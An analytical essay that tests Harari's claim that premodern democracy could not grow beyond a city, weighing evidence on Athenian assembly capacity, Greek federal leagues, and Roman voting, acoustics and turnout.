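# Were Athens and the Roman Republic limited by information technology? Harari's claim and the historical evidence

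## What does Harari claim about ancient democracy?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose books have sold more than 50 million copies, according to *Yuval Noah Harari*, an El País interview (Jiménez Barca, 2026). His book *Nexus* (2024) is a history of how people have shared information, from Stone Age stories to artificial intelligence (AI). In its fifth chapter, Harari argues that democracy is a conversation among citizens that can grow only as large as the means of communication allow, and that ancient democracy therefore never grew larger than a city. He thinks newspapers and broadcasting later removed that limit, and that AI may now unsettle the democracies that developed with them.

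The ancient part of the argument rests mostly on Athens and Rome. Athens, a Greek city with the countryside around it, was a democracy from about 508 to 322 BCE. Its citizens debated and voted directly on laws and policy in the Assembly, a mass meeting open to every adult male citizen. Women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote, and Harari puts the share of adults with full political rights at about 25 to 30 percent. The historian Bret Devereaux notes in *Collections* (2021), a series on his blog, that a non-citizen who voted, spoke in the Assembly or held office faced the death penalty.

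The Roman Republic ran from 509 BCE, when by tradition the Romans expelled their last king, to 27 BCE, when Augustus became the first emperor. Adult male citizens elected officials every year, including the two consuls who shared the highest executive power, and they voted on laws. They had to vote in person at Rome, and they voted in groups, each casting a single vote decided by its majority. The Republic also had a Senate, a council made up largely of former officials, and tribunes, who could block what other officials did. As in Athens, women and slaves could not vote, but citizenship spread much further than it did there. Freed slaves could become citizens, and their children could even hold public office, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Roman Citizenship*. Rome also gave citizenship to whole communities it had conquered, and Harari's account of the Republic depends on this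 practice.

### Democracy as a kind of network

In *Nexus*, Harari defines a dictatorship as a centralised information network without strong self-correcting mechanisms, and a democracy as a distributed network that has them. In a centralised network, information flows to one hub, where the ruler makes the important decisions. Firms, towns, associations and families in a distributed network share information with each other and settle most matters without asking the government.

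A self-correcting mechanism is an institution that finds and repairs a system's errors, such as an election, a court or a free press. Elections let voters admit a mistake and try someone else. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels for the magazine Noema, Harari said that elections alone are not enough, because a ruler who controls the courts and the media can hold one every four years and win each time with 90 percent of the vote. Harari also distinguishes democracy from majority rule. If 51 percent of voters choose a government that then disenfranchises the other 49 percent, it has broken the mechanism that could have removed it.

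Harari describes democracy both as a self-correcting network and as a conversation, and he treats the two as one thing. But a large country could have a distributed, self-correcting network without a national conversation. This would happen if every town ran its own affairs and voters regularly removed bad officials, but people in the north never heard what people in the south were arguing about.

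### From the hunting band to the radio

Harari's account begins with hunter-gatherers, whose most typical political system, on his reading of the archaeological and anthropological evidence, was democracy. People in a small band could all talk to one another. Even where a chief dominated, as among the salmon-fishing peoples of northwestern America, anyone with a complaint could usually get close enough for him to hear it, and he had no way to stop the others from talking or organising against him. Farming and then writing changed this, because large states with written records could gather information at the centre.

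Small city-states could still hold the conversation, and Harari cites early Sumer, in what is now Iraq, and classical Greece as examples. In a 2024 interview with Sean Illing of Vox, he said that when Athens was deciding whether to go to war with Sparta, a large share of the population could gather in one place and argue about it. He considers these cities less inclusive than the hunter-gatherer bands had been.

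Harari uses Rome as an example of the democratic conversation breaking down. He describes the early Romans, who had annual elections, paired consuls and tribunes, as "fiercely committed to the democratic ideal". He writes in *Nexus* that Rome then extended citizenship to the Latins, the Italians and finally Gauls and Syrians. As it did so, he says, the popular assembly, the tribunes, the Senate and the consuls gradually lost power, until the Caesar family established one-man rule in the late first century BCE.

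Harari argues that assemblies weakened as the number of citizens grew because millions of people spread over thousands of kilometres had no way to talk to each other in real time. *Information has no essential link to truth* (2025), Christopher Wink's notes on the book, records a second requirement, that most people have enough education to follow the discussion. In Harari's view, Roman democracy was "simply unworkable" at that size and with that technology, so Augustus and his successors did not sabotage it. He points out that Plato and Aristotle had already argued that democracy could work only in small cities.

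He also points out that towns went on electing their own officials under the emperors. Election notices survive on the walls at Pompeii, including one that recommends a candidate because he provides good bread. This is what we would expect if size was the obstacle to democracy. However, an emperor had much less to fear from a town choosing its magistrates than from a free election for consul, so a purely political explanation fits the survival of local elections about as well.

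Finally, in modern times, newspapers, the telegraph, radio and television let millions of people follow the same debate. Harari says mass media made large democracy "possible, rather than inevitable". They also made totalitarianism possible, by which he means the attempt to control what everyone in a country does and says all the time. An ordinary autocrat faces no legal limits but many technical ones. The emperor Nero could not supervise millions of peasants in distant villages, whereas Stalin could address the whole Soviet Union at once by radio and monitor his administrators by telegraph. China's Qin Empire tried something close to totalitarian control in the third century BCE, but it collapsed after about 15 years. Harari concludes that large premodern states tended to be autocratic without being totalitarian.

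In discussing totalitarianism, Harari explains Nero's weakness partly by a lack of money, since the tax base of a farming economy could not pay for many officials. He does not apply this explanation to democracy, but the same poverty might have limited a large ancient democracy. A farmer who had to leave his fields for two weeks to vote in a distant capital would have lost that working time however quickly the news reached him.

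### Three claims that can come apart

Harari stated the argument most concisely in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024), a New York Times essay published days before the book. Together, the essay and the book contain three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Name | Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size claim | No large democracy was possible before modern means of mass communication | A large premodern state that was a democracy |
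| Rome claim | Rome's popular government failed because the state outgrew its means of communication | Evidence that something else brought it down |
| Technology-change claim | A major change in information technology is likely to cause political upheaval in democracies | Major changes that democracies absorbed without upheaval |

Even if the size claim is true and nobody could have run a large democracy with messengers and scrolls, the Roman Republic might have fallen for another reason first, such as generals whose soldiers were more loyal to them than to the state. Harari allows for this. When he talked to Gardels, he used the fall of the Republic as an example of a subject on which the whole truth is complicated and involves many factors.

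The Rome claim could also be true while the size claim is false. Roman citizens had to come to Rome to vote, and the further the state spread, the fewer of them could take part or follow public affairs. That might have ended the Republic. But another state of the same size, with the same roads and messengers, could have used representation, sending a few people to decide for the many who stayed at home. If such a state could have worked, Rome failed because of its technology combined with its voting rules, and a large democracy was possible with the technology of the time.

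Harari's claim about technological change is the one that matters for AI, and it is the least connected to the other two. In the *Times* essay, he argues in a single sentence that because modern democracy depends on modern information technology, any major change in that technology is likely to bring upheaval. This doesn't follow. If a large democracy needs at least newspapers, taking them away would be dangerous, but adding radio might do no harm. Harari also needs to show that the new technology damages the conversation the old one supported. He believes this about social media and fears it about bots that pass for people, but the evidence has to come from modern democracies.

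Harari's claim about modern democracies also doesn't depend on his claim about ancient ones. If historians found a large and thriving ancient democracy, today's democracies might still depend on their newspapers and broadcasters, and might still be in trouble if something displaced them. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that in London in October 2026 Harari repeated his diagnosis that people have the most sophisticated information technology in history and can no longer agree. He may be right about that regardless of what happened in Rome.

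### How democratic, and how large?

A single counterexample would disprove the size claim, but it is hard to decide what would count as one. Harari calls democracy a continuum, "never a matter of all or nothing", and in *Nexus* he places some very restricted systems on it. One is the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state whose nobles elected their king. Between 3,000 and 7,000 people usually took part in those elections in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and the highest turnout was 11,271, in 1669. Another is the United States in 1824, when about a quarter of adults had the right to vote and the country had more slaves than voters. Harari still counts it as a democracy, mainly because it had strong self-correcting mechanisms, but also because other large states of the time were much worse.

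By that standard, the Roman Republic is a serious candidate for a democracy. It had competitive annual elections and officials who could check one another. The economist John Matsusaka (2026) scored both the Republic and Athens on two indexes built for modern states, Polity5 and the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, and both rated as democracies, with flaws. It's unclear how much these scores show. Polity5 rates how a state chooses and restrains its rulers, so its score is little evidence of how many Romans could get to the voting place.

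Looser definitions of democracy add more candidates. A team led by the archaeologist Gary Feinman examined 31 ancient societies in Europe, Asia and the Americas and found that shared, inclusive government was far more common than scholars once believed, according to the Field Museum (2026). The museum's account treats democracy as the sharing of decision-making power among the people, with or without elections. These findings don't refute Harari's claim about size, because a society with shared government may have been small or may have shared power among only a few. But the claim that there was "no large democracy" can't be judged true or false without specifying how widely power must be shared.

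Harari could reply that he defines a large democracy more strictly, as a state in which citizens across the whole territory take part in one public conversation. That would make his claim about size much easier to defend but also much less interesting. If millions of people can hold a conversation only through mass media, then no ancient state could have met this definition, and historians would have nothing to check. The remaining question would be whether democracy needs such a conversation, or whether local debate and representation are enough.

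A separate problem is that Harari describes Rome's size in two ways. In the *Times* essay, he names Rome with Athens as one of the "small city-states" where premodern democracy existed. In the book, he says Rome outgrew its democracy by spreading across Italy and beyond. Each description fits some period. Rome began as a small city-state, but it dominated peninsular Italy by the mid-third century BCE and much of the Mediterranean by 100 BCE, when it still held elections every year.

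Harari would need to revise his account whether or not Rome was still a democracy in 100 BCE. If it was, a large democracy existed without newspapers, and his claim about size is false unless he weakens it to say that such a state could not last. If Rome had already stopped being a democracy, popular government failed well before the Caesars, and he would need to date the failure earlier and explain what went wrong then. Most Italians received citizenship around 90 BCE, some sixty years before Augustus, which is early enough to have contributed to the Republic's end. Rome did not extend citizenship to free people throughout the provinces, including Gaul and Syria, until 212 CE, more than two centuries after the Republic ended.

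According to Reason's critical review, *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari sometimes retreats to a weaker claim, that the Republic's communications could not have supported a mass democracy across the entire empire. This version avoids most of these problems and is easier to believe than the stronger claim about Rome. But it concerns a government that nobody in Rome tried to set up, and it doesn't explain why the Republic ended.

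## How did Athens hold a public debate, and could Greek democracy grow beyond one city?

Harari describes a large share of the Athenian population gathering in one place to argue about going to war. That place was the Pnyx, a rocky slope in the city that was too small to hold most of the citizens. James Miller's *Can Democracy Work?*, excerpted on ReadingGroupGuides, estimates that Athens had perhaps 60,000 citizens in 431 BCE and about 30,000 a century later. For most of that time the Pnyx held roughly 6,000. The Athenians therefore needed other ways to involve people who were not at the meeting, and some of these might also have worked over a larger area.

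### One decision, from the village to the courts

In 368 BCE the Athenians made Dionysius I, the tyrant of Syracuse in Sicily, a citizen of their democracy. He was an odd choice, but his case is a useful example because a courtroom speech and several inscriptions preserve the rules for granting citizenship.

The process started in the demes, the villages and neighbourhoods that registered citizens. They supplied the members of the Council of 500, which prepared the Assembly's business. Councillors were chosen by lot, had to be over thirty and could serve only twice. Fifty came from each of ten "tribes", which the reformer Cleisthenes had created after 508 BCE by combining communities from the coast, the plain and the hills. A hill farmer chosen for the Council therefore worked for a year with men from other parts of the territory. Over twenty years the Council had 10,000 places to fill, so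 given the two-term limit, at least 5,000 different men must have served.

The Council's agenda went to the Assembly, which by the mid-fourth century met at least forty times a year. Any citizen could speak or make a proposal, and the meeting usually voted by show of hands. Most decrees needed only one vote, but a grant of citizenship needed a second. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen reconstructs this second vote in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?* (1976) ("ecclesia" is Greek for the Assembly). At the next meeting, before other business began, citizens dropped ballots into urns, probably at the entrance. There was no further debate, and the grant took effect only if at least 6,000 people voted. The decree for Dionysius is the first known case of this double vote.

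A citizen could still challenge an Assembly decree in court, and a majority of the jurors could quash it (Hansen 2010, *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens*). This was a self-correcting mechanism in Harari's sense, and it gave citizens another chance to hear the arguments.

Much of the argument happened outside these institutions. In *Democracy Ancient and Modern*, the historian Moses Finley describes the weeks before the Assembly voted to invade Sicily in 415 BCE (passage reprinted in the blog post *A World Without Media*, Laudator Temporis Acti, 2021). Finley writes that men discussed the invasion in shops and taverns, in the town square and over dinner, before many of them met on the Pnyx for the formal debate.

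### How many citizens could take part?

Hansen estimated the capacity of the Pnyx from its excavated remains. He asked an architect who designed lecture halls and a consultant on sports centres how much space a seated person needs at a large outdoor meeting, and settled on 0.4 square metres. The first auditorium covered about 2,400 square metres, which gives a capacity of 6,000 people. The Athenians rebuilt it twice, and *The Athenian Ecclesia and the Assembly-Place on the Pnyx* (Hansen 1982) revised the dates of each phase. Dividing Hansen's capacities by Miller's citizen numbers gives a rough estimate of the share of citizens who could attend a single meeting.

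| Phase of the Pnyx | Maximum capacity | Citizens | Share who could attend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 460 to 400 BCE | 6,000 | 60,000 (in 431 BCE) | 10% |
| About 400 to 340 BCE | 6,000 to 8,000 | about 30,000 | 20 to 27% |
| After about 340 BCE | 13,400 | about 30,000 | 45% |

The citizen number in the middle row comes from a slightly later date, and the figure of 8,000 depends on a disputed reconstruction of the site. Hansen also doubts that 13,400 people ever came. But by any of these numbers, most citizens were absent when the Assembly made a decision.

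Hansen argues from the citizenship votes that ordinary meetings filled more of the 6,000 places than the 2,000 to 3,000 historians used to assume. More than sixty people are known to have received citizenship by decree between 368 BCE and the end of the democracy in 322, and the true number was probably in the hundreds. Each grant needed its own ballot of 6,000. The Athenians can't have reserved these ballots for principal meetings, because two surviving decrees passed their first vote at a principal meeting, so the second vote, which was the ballot of 6,000, fell at an ordinary one. Hansen also argues that officials had to count carefully, because a political opponent would have gone to court over a vote that fell ten short.

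Attendance also changed a great deal while the technology stayed the same. During the war with Sparta in the late fifth century, turnout was apparently poor. Officials herded people out of the marketplace with a paint-covered rope and fined anyone it marked. In the 390s the city began paying citizens to attend. Hansen argues that the Pnyx then regularly filled up and latecomers had to go home. Part of his evidence is a comedy by Aristophanes in which women disguised as men get up early to take the places before the men arrive. A comedy is weak evidence for procedure, but the joke would make little sense if there had always been room.

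Pay mattered because a poor man who attended lost a day's work. Aristotle wrote in *Politics*, in the fourth century BCE, that in the newest kind of democracy the poor actually take part because pay gives them the leisure to do so, whereas farmers scattered over the countryside tend to stay away. At least within Athens, then, money and working time, as well as the reach of the human voice, limited participation.

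These numbers conflict with Harari's requirement that people in a political conversation be within hearing range of one another. Even in Athens, most citizens missed any given debate and relied on their neighbours to tell them about it. If that still counts as a democratic conversation, then people can take part through intermediaries, and the question is over what distance this could work.

### Heralds, gossip and Stentor

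Harari has good support for the view that the Greeks could not carry a public debate very far. Finley wrote that news of public affairs in Greece travelled mainly by herald, notice board, gossip and word of mouth at meetings, and that the Greeks had nothing we would call media, let alone mass media. A notice board helps only those who pass it and can read it, and gossip gets less reliable with distance. None of these channels could have kept millions of people informed about the same debate within a few days.

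Finley argued, though, that politicians had to deal with citizens face to face because they had no media they could control and few documents they could keep secret. This let citizens hold them to account more directly, so the lack of media strengthened popular control in a small state, even if it would have prevented it in a very large one.

Finley illustrates the importance of the herald with a line in which Aristotle asks who could be herald to an enormous city unless he had the lungs of Stentor, a figure in Homer with an exceptionally loud voice. The line resembles Harari's argument, and Harari cites both Aristotle and Plato in support. But the Stentor line comes from Aristotle's plan for an ideal city that is not a democracy. Aristotle excludes craftsmen, traders and farmers from its citizenship because he thinks they lack the leisure that virtue and politics require.

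Aristotle's reasons for limiting the city's size apply to any government under law, including an aristocracy as much as a democracy. He argues that a huge population is hard to keep in order and to command in war. Citizens who don't know one another's characters will choose bad officials and judge lawsuits badly, and foreigners will easily pass as citizens. He concludes that the population should be large enough to be self-sufficient but small enough to "be taken in at one view".

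Where Aristotle discusses democracy and size together, he connects democracy with larger cities. He suggests that now that cities have grown, it may be hard for any constitution other than democracy to arise. He also says that the most complete form of democracy appeared last, after cities had become much bigger and had the revenue to pay people for attending. He criticizes this form because he thinks the poor rule in it instead of the laws. He prefers a democracy of farmers, which he thinks is easy to set up where much of the land lies far from the city, because the farmers are too busy and too distant to hold many meetings. Aristotle thinks a moderate distance makes democracy more orderly, whereas Harari treats distance as an obstacle to it.

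The case for citing Plato is weaker. Harari's endnote lists three articles about population, one of which is Lianos (2022), *Population and steady-state economy in Plato and Aristotle*. According to Lianos, Plato's planned city in the *Laws* has 5,040 farmers. Plato chose this number because it is divisible by every number from one to ten, which makes it convenient for contracts and other dealings. The size of the city depends on how much land its people need for a moderate life and how many men it needs for defence. Plato also says that a state has no greater good than its citizens knowing one another, which is closer to Harari's concern. But Lianos writes about the balance between people and land, and he doesn't discuss whether democracy can work in a large state.

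Harari could fairly say that Aristotle would still have thought a democracy of millions impossible. Lianos quotes a line from the *Nicomachean Ethics* in which Aristotle says that a community of a hundred thousand is no longer a city. But Harari's argument depends on democracy being harder to run at a large scale than other kinds of lawful government, and Aristotle's remark doesn't show that.

### A city of strangers

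Attica, the territory of Athens, was about the size of Rhode Island, and most of its people lived in inland villages. Someone in an outlying village might need a day or more to walk to the Pnyx. Finley's claim that every man at the Sicilian debate knew a considerable number of the others is plausible, but a man who knew 300 of the 6,000 people there would still have known only one in twenty.

The political scientist and historian Josiah Ober argues that Athens was much too large for everyone to know everyone, yet was governed well enough to outdo most of its rivals. In *Liberty was Born from Endless Meetings*, a review of Ober's book *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008), Cosma Shalizi says Ober wants to refute the idea that participatory democracy is useless above the scale of a kibbutz or a small New England village. On that view, larger bodies either become hopelessly inefficient or end up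 ruled by a few people behind the scenes.

Ober argues that Athenian institutions gathered knowledge from people scattered across Attica and put it to use. In *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, he divides this work into aggregation, alignment and codification.

Aggregation means bringing together what different people know. Suppose the city is planning to build warships. One councillor's neighbours cut timber, another has rowed in the fleet, and a third knows which contractor cheated the city last time. None of them could plan the fleet alone, but serving together on the Council for a year gives them a reason to listen to each other. Councillors are chosen by lot from every district, so the Council includes men from places that a group of friends in the city would overlook. After their year, they go home knowing more people and with some experience of government, and their neighbours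 can ask them about both.

Alignment means getting people to act together without a commander directing each of them. This is easier when everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. Public festivals helped produce this shared knowledge. At the yearly festival of Dionysus, for instance, the Council sat together by tribe in the best seats of the theatre, before a large crowd of citizens and visitors. Codification means writing down rules and procedures so that people can use them again. Ober, in *Learning from Athens*, says the Athenians also archived information and standardised routines that had worked. A new councillor could then take up his job without rediscovering how to do it.

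Ober's account shows that a democracy could work well when most of its citizens were strangers to one another. It's less clear how much larger such a democracy could grow. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2009) lists face-to-face deliberation among the institutions that Ober considers crucial to the success of democracies. Such deliberation requires travel, but a council needs only a few hundred people to make the trip. If villages in Attica could send councillors to Athens, towns several days away could presumably have done the same, though people at home would have heard back more slowly and had less chance to object.

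### What kept Athens small?

The Athenians never opened their own Council to other cities in this way, and their main reasons don't seem to have been technical. Under Cleisthenes, a free man with an Athenian father could be a citizen. In 451 BCE the Assembly restricted citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. This excluded residents of Attica who could hear a herald as well as any citizen, so Athens had not reached the limits of its communications when it turned them away. Miller observes that the exclusions became stricter as the regime became more democratic, and that the Athenians came to think of themselves as a people born from their own soil.

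The Athenians treated their allies in a similar way. In the fifth century they turned an alliance of Greek cities, many of them on Aegean islands, into an empire. Harari notes that the people of Naxos and Thasos had to obey the Assembly but could not vote in it. Athens did not offer its allies citizenship, with rare exceptions such as Samos, which received it near the end of the war with Sparta. Yet orders, tribute and warships regularly crossed the sea between Athens and these islands, and the same ships could have carried delegates.

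Distance could explain why the Athenians didn't admit their allies to the Assembly. A vote at Athens would have been worth little to a farmer on Naxos who could rarely make the voyage, and Harari might say that the Athenians kept their democracy at a workable size for this reason. But the allies could also share power through delegates, and at first they did. According to the historian Thucydides, the alliance began with a common council that met on the island of Delos. Athens later made the decisions alone, and the simplest explanation is that ruling the allies was more profitable. When the Athenians founded a second alliance in the early 370s BCE, the allies again had a council, so the sea didn't prevent one.

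Athenian democracy was abolished in 322 BCE, after the kingdom of Macedon, to the north, defeated Athens and its allies. It didn't end because citizens could no longer talk to each other, as the Pnyx was by then at its largest. Being small may have made Athens easier to conquer, but that is a military weakness, and a city with the same army and better communications would have had it too.

### Democracy above the city

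Other Greeks did build governments larger than a city. In a federal league, cities kept their own governments but shared institutions for matters such as war and foreign policy. Many leagues used some form of representation, and so did some single cities. Aristotle mentions that at Mantinea, in southern Greece, the people debated policy, but a committee drawn in turn from the whole citizen body elected the officials. He counts this as a kind of democracy. *Representative Government in Greek and Roman History* (1955), by the historian J. A. O. Larsen, is a book-length study of the subject.

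Boeotia, the region next to Attica, had a representative system by the late fifth century BCE. According to an anonymous Greek historian whose work survives on papyrus, the Boeotians divided their land into districts. Each district sent the same number of men to a federal council and supplied a matching share of troops and taxes. A large city counted as several districts, while small towns shared one, so representation roughly followed size. This is recognisably the principle behind a modern parliament. The Greeks therefore knew how to represent a region fairly, but Boeotia was not a large democracy. It was not much larger than Attica, and only men with a certain amount of property had full political rights.

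The Achaean League is a more serious problem for the size claim. It began as a group of small cities in the northern Peloponnese, the peninsula of southern Greece, and by the second century BCE it covered nearly all of the peninsula, which is several times the size of Attica. Its cities shared laws, coinage, judges and a council, and elected a general every year to lead them. The historian Polybius wrote that no constitution was more truly democratic, and that only the lack of a common wall kept the Peloponnese from being a single city.

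Polybius was hardly neutral, since he and his father both held high office in the league. By his time, Greeks also often used the word "democracy" for any state that governed itself without a king. The league's meetings were open to many ordinary citizens in principle, but a poor man from a distant city could seldom afford the journey. Polybius reports that a foreign king once offered the Achaeans a fund to pay their councillors, but they refused it because they suspected a bribe. Athens had filled the Pnyx by paying people to come. The league was larger than Athens, but without such pay the well-off probably dominated its meetings, making it less democratic.

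The Lycian League, on the southwest coast of what is now Turkey, went furthest in adjusting votes to population. Strabo, a geographer in the time of Augustus, says its larger cities had more votes in a common congress than its smaller ones and paid more of the costs. The congress chose the league's officials and judges. Strabo doesn't explain how each city picked its delegates, so it's hard to say how democratic the league was. By his time, Rome had taken over the league's decisions about war and peace.

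None of these leagues was a democracy of millions. Lianos cites an estimate that all of Greece had about three million inhabitants in the late fifth century BCE, and no league governed more than part of it. If "large" means millions of citizens, the claim about size holds. But the broader idea that popular government in the ancient world stayed the size of a city is wrong, or at least is true only under a strict definition of democracy. Harari writes that no large kingdom or empire is known to have worked democratically, and the leagues don't contradict this, because they were neither kingdoms nor empires.

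He could also object that farmers at opposite ends of the Peloponnese were not taking part in one conversation. They probably weren't, at least not in the way that two men in an Athenian tavern were. But they could argue at home, send people to a federal meeting and hear back from them, much as an Athenian villager could through his councillors. The system grew less democratic with distance, because the journeys were longer and fewer people could afford them. It still worked beyond a single city, though. Roman armies defeated the Achaean League in the second century BCE, so we don't know how much further it could have grown.

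## Did the Roman Republic fail because its citizens could no longer talk to one another?

When Rome defeated the Achaean League, it already had far more citizens than Athens ever did, and they had to vote in person rather than through delegates. A law of the 350s BCE banned assemblies held away from Rome (Matsusaka 2025, *The democratic institutions of the Roman Republic*). By the first century BCE, some voters lived at the toe of Italy, about 700 kilometres from Rome. At 30 kilometres a day, they would have walked for more than three weeks each way.

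Distances like these make Harari's claim about Rome plausible, but they could have ruined Roman popular government only if it had depended on many citizens hearing the arguments and voting.

### Debate and voting

In 66 BCE the tribune Gaius Manilius wanted Pompey, a popular general, to take over a war in the east. Unlike ordinary citizens, a tribune could propose laws, but he had to post his bill and then wait about 24 days, which covered three market days. In the meantime officials held *contiones* (singular *contio*), public meetings at which politicians addressed the people but nobody voted. *The Acoustics of Contiones, or How Many Romans Could Have Heard Speakers* (Kopij and Pilch, 2019) describes the argument over Manilius's bill. His opponents warned that giving one man so much power would lead to tyranny. Cicero supported the bill in his first political speech to the people. After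 a last round of speeches, citizens voted on the bill as written, and it passed.

The official who called a contio chose its subject and speakers. In practice, the speakers were nearly always senators, according to Morstein-Marx's *‘Cultural Hegemony’ and the Roman Elite* (2013). Everyone else could only listen, cheer or shout, whereas in Athens any citizen could address the Assembly.

Romans voted on most laws and elected junior officials in 35 districts called tribes, and 18 tribes made a majority. They elected consuls and other senior officials in 193 groups called centuries, to which citizens were assigned mainly by wealth and age. The richest citizens controlled 88 of the 97 centuries needed to win, while all those without property shared one.

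Voting by tribe gave some protection to people who lived far away. The residents of Rome belonged mostly to four tribes, so however many came, they could not outvote the other 31. Even if only a few men arrived from a distant tribe, they cast its whole vote. *Athens, Rome, and the Political Economy of Ancient Assemblies* (Matsusaka 2025) models a state in which country people pay to travel and city people don't. In the model, group voting more than offset the city's advantage, tilting decisions towards the countryside, whereas paying people to attend, as Athens did, increased the city's advantage.

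This works only if the people who made the journey wanted the same things as their neighbours at home, and they were probably often richer. *Geography and the Reform of the Comitia Centvriata* argues that a change to the voting centuries in the third century BCE gave fairer weight to rich citizens from distant areas, which did little for poor farmers there. A man who moved to Rome could also stay in his old tribe, so some of the "rural" votes came from city residents.

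### Was this a democracy?

Historians used to think that a few noble families ran the Republic and controlled poorer voters through patronage. In the 1980s Fergus Millar challenged this view. He pointed out that the people passed every law and elected every senior official, and that politicians spent much of their careers trying to persuade crowds in the Forum, Rome's main square. Yakobson's *The People's Voice and the Speakers' Platform* traces the modern debate about the people's power to Millar's work.

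Henrik Mouritsen, one of Millar's main critics, concludes in *Leaders and Masses in the Roman Republic* (2017) that the assemblies gave formal consent to decisions that leaders had already made. Leaving aside some doubtful early stories, he finds five or six bills that voters rejected between 209 and 104 BCE, and no securely documented rejection in the first century BCE. In 200 BCE voters rejected a war against Macedon, but the consul called them to another contio, made a speech and had them vote again, and this time they agreed.

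Karl-Joachim Hölkeskamp, another critic of Millar, emphasises the political culture that nobles and ordinary citizens shared. In his view, most Romans accepted that men of high rank should lead. Nobles competed for the people's favour, but only over which of them would hold office.

Defenders of popular power reply that politicians tested their bills at public meetings (contiones) and withdrew the unpopular ones, so voters rarely needed to reject anything. Mouritsen doubts this, because weeks could pass between a contio and the vote, and a different crowd might turn up. But his count covers only laws. In elections, voters chose between rivals every year, and candidates canvassed well beyond Rome. A campaign handbook attributed to Cicero's brother advises a candidate for consul to find supporters in every colony, village and farm in Italy.

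Harari's claim about Rome is harder to defend whichever side of this debate is right. Mouritsen thinks the Romans never meant their assemblies to gather a large share of the citizens, and he explicitly denies that low attendance was a side effect of expansion. If he is right, expansion had no mass conversation to destroy. If Millar is right, crowds of a few thousand held real power in a state with hundreds of thousands of citizens, so popular government survived for a long time under the conditions that Harari considers fatal.

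### How many Romans could hear a speech?

Kopij and Pilch used a three-dimensional computer model of the Forum to estimate how many people could understand a speech at a contio. They traced 200,000 rays of sound from a speaker on a platform as the rays bounced off the buildings, and calculated where a listener could understand the words. They multiplied that area by a likely crowd density of three to five people per square metre. By their estimate, about 340 to 375 people could follow the speech if the crowd was noisy, 1,280 to 1,420 with typical noise, and 5,900 to 6,650 in near silence.

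They had no model of the Forum as it was under the Republic, so they adapted one of the late imperial Forum. Caesar had demolished the Republic's main speakers' platform, so they tested its imperial replacement and the steps of the Temple of Castor instead. They also left out places where the sound quality was "poor". Including these would raise the typical audience to more than 4,000, though many of those people would have missed parts of the speech.

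A 2023 simulation of two other sites in Rome, the Capitoline Hill and the Temple of Bellona, gives similar results, with about 180 to 510 listeners in a noisy crowd, 1,040 to 2,260 with typical noise, and 8,700 to 14,600 in near silence. The assumed noise level affects the results more than the choice of site. A different simulation of the old platform in the Forum used a recording of a papal crowd in St Peter's Square as the background noise and found that 9,200 to 10,600 people could understand a speech very well.

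*Acoustic Simulation of Julius Caesar's Battlefield Speeches* (Boren, 2018) found the same sensitivity to noise in two speeches that Caesar said he gave to his army in 48 BCE. After a defeat at Dyrrachium, Caesar could plausibly have reached all 14,000 of his men if they stood close around him and kept quiet. Before the battle of Pharsalus, with the army already on the move, only about 500 to 700 out of 22,000 could have understood him. Boren accepted a lower standard of intelligibility than Kopij and Pilch did, which makes his estimates higher.

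Roman orators used a large repertoire of gestures, which people could watch even if they could not hear the speech. In a field test, people could make out the position of a speaker's fingers from up to about 83 metres away. In a 2026 reconstruction of the Forum around 54 BCE, the area within that distance in front of the old platform measures 5,601 square metres. It would hold 5,601 people at one per square metre, or 28,005 at a very tight five. These are best-case numbers for how many could see the gestures, and those who saw them could not necessarily follow the argument. In Archaeology's *Did the Layout of the Roman Forum Impact Political Speech?*, Kopij says that later rebuilding under Caesar and Augustus made assemblies more fragmented and easier to control. However, the main platform's viewing area hardly changed. The Temple of Castor lost more of its viewing area because a new temple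 to Caesar blocked part of the view.

Mouritsen estimates that the space in front of the Temple of Castor could hold 15,000 to 20,000 people, but that fewer than 10,000 could vote on a law in a day. Romans elected consuls in a large enclosure outside the city. The historian Lily Ross Taylor thought it could hold 70,000 voters, but Mouritsen prefers about 20,000, because part of the space must have served as a forecourt. By comparison, the census of 70/69 BCE counted 910,000 adult male citizens, according to Matsusaka.

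| Activity | People | Share of 910,000 citizens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing a speech in the Forum, noisy crowd | 336 to 375 | 0.04% |
| Hearing a speech in the Forum, typical crowd | 1,284 to 1,423 | 0.14 to 0.16% |
| Hearing a speech in the Forum, near silence | 5,929 to 6,651 | 0.65 to 0.73% |
| Seeing finger gestures from the old platform | 5,601 to 28,005 | 0.6 to 3.1% |
| Voting on a law in the Forum (Mouritsen) | under 10,000 | under 1.1% |
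| Voting for consuls (Mouritsen) | about 20,000 | 2.2% |
| Voting for consuls (Taylor) | 70,000 | 7.7% |

Historians' estimates of turnout fall in the same range. According to *Elections in the Roman Republic*, Mouritsen prefers 1 to 3 percent, while Morstein-Marx finds it hard to imagine more than about 10 percent even at the largest votes. The Pnyx in Athens could hold 10 to 45 percent of the citizens, depending on the period.

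Distance explains only part of this difference. Millar thought perhaps a third of Roman voters, some 300,000 men, lived in Rome. Fewer than 10,000 people could vote on a law, or about 3 percent of the voters living there. Attendance had also been low long before Rome extended citizenship to all of Italy. Until 145 BCE, citizens voted on laws in the Comitium, an enclosure at the edge of the Forum. Mouritsen estimates it had room for about 3,900 voters, far fewer than the number of male citizens living in the city. Yet historians generally regard much of that period as the Republic's most stable.

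### How news travelled

Citizens who missed a speech could hear about it from someone else. In *Political Conversations in Late Republican Rome* (2022), the historian Cristina Rosillo-López treats conversation outside the formal meetings as a normal part of Roman politics, in which people gathered information, sounded each other out and negotiated. Much of the evidence comes from Cicero's letters, so we know much more about how senators talked than about how shopkeepers or farmers did.

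A few sources show news circulating more widely. Mouritsen cites a speech from 161 BCE that mentions boys going to the Forum to find out who was speaking for and against a bill and how many tribes had voted each way. In 51 BCE a friend wrote to Cicero, then on his way to govern a province, that the idlers around the speakers' platform had spread a false report of Cicero's death. The friend also sent him a digest of decrees and gossip that he had paid someone to compile. In 59 BCE, according to the biographer Suetonius, Caesar introduced a published daily record of the business of the Senate and the people.

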